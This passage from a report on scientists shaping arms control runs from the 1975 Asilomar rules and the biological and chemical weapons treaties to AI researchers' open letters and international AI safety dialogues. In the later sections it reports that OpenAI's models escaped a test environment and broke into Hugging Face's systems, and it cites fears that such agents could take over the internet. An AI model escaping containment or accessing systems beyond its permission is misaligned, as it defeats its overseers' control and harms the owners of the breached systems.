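The participants relied more on biological barriers than on physical ones such as air locks. They wanted researchers to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and vectors that could not move into other bacteria, so that anything spilled by accident would die out. Geneticists at the meeting realised that they could breed such strains, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments remained off limits at any level of containment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

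The statement asked individual scientists to follow the rules voluntarily until national bodies produced their own. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued its rules in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1981 it withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the rules. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

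*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopaedia article, says that the NIH's current guidelines are modelled on the meeting's, and that the meeting's wider significance remains controversial. Some participants later thought they had overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was soon campaigning against the rules. But the statement had said from the start that many of the hazards might prove less serious than its authors suspected, and it asked for regular reassessment. Their caution seems reasonable, since they could not yet measure the hazards.

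The biologists influenced the content of the rules as clearly as scientists did in any nuclear case, but their circumstances were unusually favourable. The people who wrote the rules also did the experiments and would have been the first to fall ill. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money. When AI researchers drew up a set of principles at Asilomar in 2017, they had no comparable funder to enforce them.

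The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow. The statement covers laboratory accidents and, briefly, the later use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture. It does not discuss altering human genes or mention weapons. Its rules assume that researchers want to avoid causing harm. The experiments it ruled out, with toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, were also among the most useful for designing a weapon.

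### What scientists contributed to the weapons ban

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Pugwash held a conference on these weapons in August 1959. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Robinson, 1998) describes it as the first meeting of the Cold War at which experts from East and West discussed them. One Soviet participant, the chemist Mikhail Dubinin, estimated the lethal dose of a new type of nerve agent on the skin at about two milligrams. At the time, even the chemical identity of these substances was secret in the West. The conference concluded that inspection for chemical and biological weapons seemed "incomparably more difficult" than for atomic ones.

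Four years later, some of the biologists decided to test that conclusion. On a beach in Dubrovnik, they discussed a little-known inspection system in Western Europe, under which a small team visited laboratories and examined production records and research trends. They proposed trying a similar system in a few countries from both blocs and neutral Europe. Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare in 1964, and the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament funded, took over the group's practical work. SIPRI later published an account of its visits to biological laboratories in several countries.

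The scientists disagreed about whether to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested concentrating on biological weapons in 1966. Britain proposed a separate treaty on them in 1968, because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and was unlikely to accept limits on chemical weapons. SIPRI publicly opposed the split, fearing that it would seem to condone chemical warfare. Britain went ahead, although its ministers had by then heard about SIPRI's trial inspections.

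Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had the best access in Washington. He began studying biological weapons in 1963, during a summer job at the US arms-control agency. In May 1967, at Pugwash meetings in Czechoslovakia, he introduced his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger to the case for controlling such weapons. That year he also co-wrote a letter asking President Johnson to review American policy, and 5,000 other scientists signed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). When Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, Meselson wrote papers for him.

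On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and backed the British proposal. Meselson influenced the decision, but the record does not show that he was more responsible for the eventual treaty than anyone else in the world, as Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, said at a celebration of Meselson's career. The decision followed a six-month government review to which the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department also contributed. The weapons were unreliable, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal hardly needed them. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) adds that Congress was asking questions, and that Britain had let Washington know a treaty was possible if the United States acted first. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him.

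Meselson's part in a narrower decision is easier to trace. Nixon's announcement had not settled what would happen to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce and chemists can sometimes make too. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", which circulated privately in January 1970. In February Nixon gave up toxins as well. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, says that Nixon did so because of him. That may overstate his role, but the paper addressed this question a few weeks before Nixon decided it.

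Robinson doubts that there would have been a treaty without such contacts. He worked on the subject for Pugwash and SIPRI for decades, and The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* describes him and Meselson as close partners in lobbying governments, so he was not a detached observer. He also calls his conclusions tentative.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

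By early 1971 the negotiators had decided not to seek serious verification measures. Robinson writes that this suited the United States and the Soviet Union for different reasons. The American government had already given up the weapons on its own, so it thought it had little to lose if others cheated, and it doubted that inspectors could catch them. The Soviet government still suspected inspectors of being spies and, as later became clear, had something to hide.

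The trial inspections therefore had almost no effect on the treaty. The biologists had tested a method before governments needed it, much as the seismologists did in Geneva. But no powerful government wanted biological inspectors in 1971, whereas the seismologists worked for governments that wanted their data.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its work on biological weapons just as it was joining the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with an international reputation, was among those who pressed for this. In 1974 he became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the post Topchiev had held when he went to Pugwash. Ovchinnikov told the political and military leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. He also had a scientific motive, because Soviet biologists were far behind after Stalin's government suppressed genetics, and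 the military could pay for modern laboratories.

The Soviet government created Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. A secret council of scientists, chaired by Viktor Zhdanov, planned much of its research. Zhdanov was the virologist who in 1958 had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox. The programme's institutes tried to make the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and to insert toxin genes into microbes. The scientists at Asilomar had agreed to restrict or postpone very similar work.

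Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, put the programme's workforce at about 60,000 at its peak in the late 1980s. He also described a factory in Kazakhstan that could have made 300 tons of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. These are largely one man's figures, and defectors sometimes exaggerate, but memoirs by other Soviet scientists and later visits by Western experts confirm that the programme was enormous.

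Most Soviet biologists probably knew nothing about the secret weapons program, and those who did risked prison if they talked. Many of those who knew believed the United States was cheating too. Alibek said he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that the weapons work there had stopped. Inspections could have reassured honest participants on both sides as well as exposing dishonest ones.

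The episode is a serious problem for the idea that scientists who share values and methods will restrain their governments. Ovchinnikov and Zhdanov clearly belonged to the international scientific community, and they helped break the treaty. Funders supported the scientists' rules at Asilomar, but Soviet funders wanted the weapons and could offer a biologist a better laboratory than he would get anywhere else.

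Scientists abroad could not reliably detect the programme either. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson investigated during the 1980s, when he could not visit the city freely, and thought the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk. The team worked out where the victims had been on a particular day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the Soviet explanation was false.

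Meselson's conclusions depended on the evidence he could get, and not simply on trust in Moscow or hostility to Washington. He and Robinson also investigated American claims that Soviet allies had attacked villages in Laos with a toxin known as "yellow rain", and concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. He could get samples in that case, but at Sverdlovsk he needed access to the site and witnesses, which only a government could give him.

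### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The treaty on biological weapons committed its members to negotiate another one on chemical weapons, which took two decades. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, it has a permanent agency, based in The Hague, that inspects military sites and private chemical plants.

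Pugwash scientists spent much of the intervening time studying inspection. Their study group on chemical weapons met 25 times between 1974 and 1992, and 312 people from 38 countries took part. Its members made trial visits to factories in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany, so chemical companies learned what inspectors would want to see long before diplomats asked them. In 1990 the group studied thiodiglycol, a solvent used by textile makers that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas. The group traced how much of it the world normally produced and consumed so that it could compare ways of detecting diversion. Robinson says the study influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. By 1992 government negotiators outnumbered the group's usual participants at its workshops.

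It also helped that the Cold War had ended, that both superpowers wanted to get rid of old and dangerous stocks, and that Iraq had recently shown what chemical weapons could do. The group's work probably made the treaty easier to finish and its inspections more practical. It is less likely to have caused the agreement, since serious negotiations began only in 1984, ten years after the group's first meeting.

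Biology is harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal usually contains tons of material, and inspectors can compare what goes into a factory with what comes out. Bacteria multiply, so a country could keep a few frozen vials and grow large quantities when needed. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and staff can sterilise the equipment before a visit. Pathogens occur in nature and in hospitals, so finding one proves little. A government may also legitimately study dangerous microbes to develop defences against them. Inspectors often have to judge the purpose of the work, which instruments cannot measure.

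The thiodiglycol study shows that chemistry has the same problem to a lesser degree. In 1959 the Pugwash scientists thought both kinds of weapon were nearly impossible to inspect, but they were too pessimistic about chemical ones. Inspection has worked well for stocks that countries declare and less well for hidden ones. Pugwash reports in *Chemical and biological weapons* that the agency in The Hague has confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stocks. In March 2018, less than six months after that confirmation, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia.

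### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

After the Cold War, governments tried to give the biological weapons treaty a verification system. In 1992 and 1993, their experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to sampling inside laboratories, in a review known as VEREX. They concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol started in 1995, and Pugwash ran workshops for diplomats and scientists alongside the talks.

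By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July. American officials argued that the system would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and the country's defensive research. Supporters replied that inspectors did not have to catch everything, because even a moderate chance of exposure would make a large programme riskier to run.

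The Soviet case partly supports both sides. American and British experts who visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 concluded that the work was offensive, but their hosts had a harmless explanation for everything and the visitors could not prove it. A programme with tens of thousands of workers would have been hard to sustain through years of such visits, though a few people in one laboratory could probably have carried on.

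The treaty now binds 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. The agreement is provisional, and any delegation can block it because the group works by consensus. Russia and Iran had raised objections at earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

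NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, over how far countries may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The group has five days to settle all this at its last session, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of the treaty's members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement.

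The most concrete gain for scientists would be a permanent body to advise the treaty's members on new research. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) says the proposal draws on the scientific advisory board of the chemical treaty. Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals and report every year. The text on verification would only set up another working group to discuss what verification might involve, and delegates have not agreed whether any arrangements the group considers could be binding.

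## Public campaigns by AI researchers, from autonomous weapons to the pace of development

AI researchers have more often gone to the public first, with open letters that thousands of people can sign, whereas the seismologists and biologists did most of their persuading in meetings with officials. Their earliest public campaign began in 2009 and sought a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. A later campaign aims to limit or slow the development of frontier AI systems, and since July 2026 many of the people asking for a slower pace have worked for the companies that build them.

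### How scientists came to oppose autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without needing human approval. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if a human makes the targeting decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

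Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Sharkey's main argument was the technical one that no machine could reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether civilian harm would be disproportionate, as the laws of war require. In October 2013 the committee published a call for a ban on autonomous weapons, signed by more than 270 computing and robotics experts from 37 countries.

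Human Rights Watch published a report on autonomous weapons in 2012, and in April 2013 it helped launch a coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, that included Sharkey's committee. That November, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to discuss these weapons in Geneva.

The most famous letters came when the subject was already on the agenda. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a letter signed by well over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers. They predicted that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would be cheap and easy to mass-produce, and would suit assassins and anyone who wanted to kill a particular ethnic group. They also acknowledged a professional interest, because they feared that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote to the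 governments in Geneva, which had just cancelled a meeting because some of them had not paid their dues.

Some roboticists disagreed. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that a machine without fear or anger might one day obey the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. He favoured a moratorium until someone had shown this, rather than a permanent ban. Better image recognition has since made Sharkey's technical argument harder to defend. The 2015 argument about cheap killing has held up better, because accurate recognition also makes a weapon better at murdering selected people.

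### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The governments were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a new protocol. The ban on blinding lasers encouraged the campaigners because governments had agreed to it in 1995, before armies widely used them. But many generals wanted autonomous weapons, which had not been true of blinding lasers.

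In August 2018, 88 states spent a week discussing autonomous weapons. According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, they approved the chair's report at 1.15 a.m., after the meeting should have ended, and its only recommendation was to keep exploring options. The next year they adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons but created no new duties.

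A review conference in December 2021 ended with states agreeing only to keep talking. According to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, Russia and the United States, both heavy investors in autonomous weapons, opposed international rules. Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called the outcome "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, while Sharkey called it a complete failure.

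Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2023, 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The Geneva talks were promptly extended to 2026, which the campaigners saw as an attempt to keep the General Assembly from taking over. Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 votes for a resolution in 2025, and 163 states supported another in October 2026.

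Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report from the UN Secretary-General on governments' views, so the United States could vote for it while opposing binding rules. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that had backed moving from the Geneva discussions to negotiations.

The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia obstructed stricter limits and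 drew out the proceedings, according to Guardian reporting relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft an agreement, which the 2021 conference did not ask them to do, but any government can still refuse to make it law.

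American and Russian diplomats have generally argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Their armies also have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more likely to hit its target. But military need does not fully explain the division, because LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

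The willing states could instead negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has urged states to start immediately with any that will join. A separate treaty would produce binding law sooner, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries that have done most to block one. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those earlier treaties, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty since the invasion of Ukraine.

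The campaign has changed how governments talk about autonomous weapons far more than it has changed the law. Many governments now speak of keeping "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced. Many also accept that some of these weapons should be banned and others only restricted. The Red Cross wants to ban those that target people or behave unpredictably. But no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots reports that military AI summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 produced only non-binding texts.

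It is hard to say how much of the change in language the scientists caused, because Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and friendly governments were making similar arguments. The scientists' most distinctive contribution was to tell diplomats that the technology was close. The 2015 signatories expected it within years rather than decades, and ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes such weapons as already here and spreading fast. The accuracy of their forecast did not make a ban easier, since armies that already use a weapon have more to give up.

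### From the Asilomar principles to red lines

The Future of Life Institute also helped start the campaign on frontier AI. In January 2017 it brought researchers, executives and others to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who responded. One principle was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety, and another was that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the principles. Their companies competed hard over the next few years, and the principles did not define what counted as cutting corners.

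In March 2023 the institute published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. No major company paused. Elon Musk, who also signed, had incorporated an AI company that same month, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt his motives.

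Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Within weeks, Britain announced its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The letters probably helped make the subject respectable for ministers, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already given them a reason to pay attention.

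The September 2025 call for red lines was more specific than the 2023 sentence, since its signatories wanted governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any prohibitions. A month after the call, another Future of Life Institute statement proposed prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

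### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

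An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, his counterpart at Meta; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

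The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Haas expected shocks of this kind to make leaders look for expert advice.

The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the decision to request the ability to slow down later, rather than a slowdown now, and not to spell out the worst risks. People with quite different views could therefore support the letter. In a comment on his signature, Danny Sawyer of Google said that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Because signatories differed in this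 way, the number of signatures shows broad support for preparing to slow down, but not for an actual slowdown.

The letter was also less international than the scientists' networks of the Cold War. The signatories addressed only the US government, and all the employers listed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* are American except the French company Mistral. Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements on AI elsewhere, but this letter contained no evidence that Chinese developers would accept the same limits.

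### What the companies and the White House did

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea almost at once. Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He argued this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that a more capable version of the group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much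 from them about controlling stronger ones.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Limits on speed are harder for companies to arrange because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to this problem for the laboratories.

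Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies considered the executives' fears exaggerated or self-serving.

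On 29 September, Donald Trump said he would "never stifle" AI. The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to have people inside and outside the companies review their technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies also signed, had played down the danger of losing control of AI.

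Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company should have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but none of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

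The accord could still acquire some legal weight. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Trump has since created an AI task force, but *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, published by iDNES.cz, describes its purpose as coordinating federal work to keep the United States in the lead.

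The employees therefore had more success with their employers than with the government they addressed. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators by early December. It had published a measure of how well its models predict text and proposed that the industry use it to track progress. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company set an experimental 14-day wait before a newly trained model could help with research on its successor's capabilities.

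These changes are real but small. OpenAI shelved a new model in late September over safety concerns, but had released another by 19 November. It is also unclear how much of the change the letter caused. Its title became the name for the idea, and Amodei linked to it in his September essay. But he had signed the letter himself, so the essay is not evidence that his employees persuaded him, and the Hugging Face attack would have worried the companies anyway.

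Amodei (2026) next proposed an American law, setting out five principles for it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments and tests. Under this law, regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

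### When scientists work for the companies

Some Cold War scientists, such as Bethe and Garwin, also took money from companies with a stake in the outcome. But weapons makers could sell only what governments would buy, whereas AI companies decide for themselves what to build next, and their employees have more direct influence over the technology than physicists outside government had over missiles.

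They also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out. Pachocki and Amodei, who warn that automated AI research may be close, have seen unreleased models and internal results. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher and vice-president at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models were trying to solve one of those tests when they broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can examine a published test, but they largely have to take the companies' word for how much AI is speeding up internal research.

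Skilled researchers are scarce, so companies have to care what they think. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies often then become interested in the same practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

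Such leverage may not last. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, when competition was fiercer and the company was less tolerant of protest. Employees who resign over safety also lose access to the evidence, and the colleagues who remain may be less concerned about safety.

Secrecy limits what employees can contribute in public. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, and the company dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. The 2026 signatories could use their names, but their published comments describe general fears and give few facts that the companies had not already disclosed.

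Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so its employees could lose a lot of money if the company slowed down. Giving up shares is one way to reduce this conflict of interest. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that the AI researcher Jacob Coxon pledged to donate his equity. Most signatories have made no such pledge, and their comments do not show whether owning shares affected what they were willing to ask for.

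### Self-interest, distraction and China

The opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) argues that Amodei wants regulation he can control. In its account, the auditors and evaluators in his plan would come from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. An industry-wide limit could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse him of trying to capture the regulators, and has answered partly by restricting his own company. The six-week delay to its training run sets Anthropic back even if no rival follows, but it is a modest sacrifice for such a rich company, and a chief executive can sincerely believe in a policy that also makes him money. The concern about evaluators is easier to address. Amodei's plan would let government agencies do the testing or license others to do it, and Congress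 could bar anyone with financial ties to a company from evaluating it.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar responded to the November essay by saying AI too powerful for humans to control must be illegal. Amodei considers a pause or ban infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Zvi objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it and its safety standards are still far too low.

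A different complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case against the 2023 pause letter. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, biased systems and the power of a few companies. They also thought the letter's warnings about powerful digital minds helped those companies by exaggerating what they had built. The objection was stronger in 2023, before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Some remedies, such as outside inspectors and public reports of serious incidents, would help with both kinds of harm.

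Trump objects that America would lose to China if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but, according to the article, probably not eliminate it.

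The argument weakens Trump's case for refusing any slowdown, but it depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. If they rely on American companies less than the article assumes, the gap would close faster. China's leading companies might also do more original work once they had less to copy.

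## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) come from China as well as the West, unlike the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They have met five times since October 2023, most recently in April 2026. Each time they spend a few days together, agree on a statement and try to get it to people in power.

Noema and the participating scientists both compare the dialogues to Pugwash. At their second meeting, the scientists wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe." They credited governments as well as scientists, which is more accurate than many accounts of Pugwash.

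### Who runs the dialogues and who takes part

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four founders of the dialogues. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Yao is a dean at Tsinghua. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

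An American non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the meetings. Fynn Heide, who had researched Chinese technology policy, and Conor McGurk founded it after helping with the first dialogue. The Forum began as part of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, which announced the split in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board. The Forum also does its own research, including a 2026 paper on verification.

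The known funding comes from private donors. Open Philanthropy, an American funder long interested in AI risk, recommended two grants to the Forum worth $1,167,513 together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. These grants total about $2.1 million, less than NRDC expected to spend on its seismic stations in their first year. The Forum also works with local partners. In Shanghai, these were an institute that Yao heads and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

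IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the first statement and 32 for the fourth. Most are professors, but some work for companies. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Nobody on the first four lists gives OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer.

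Several signatories have government ties. Fu Ying, who signed three of the first four statements, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, works at a research academy under China's industry ministry. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is an official in Singapore.

In Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the first day talking and presented a finished text the next day. In London, drafting and signing took three days. The organisers' accounts do not explain who writes the first draft or how participants settle disagreements. Someone probably prepares a draft beforehand, because two dozen people could hardly agree on a list of prohibitions in one day without one.

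The signatories also differ slightly from the attendees. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's director attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day and signed. Five of the 31 Venice signatories worked for the Forum or FAR.AI.

### From Oxford to Shanghai

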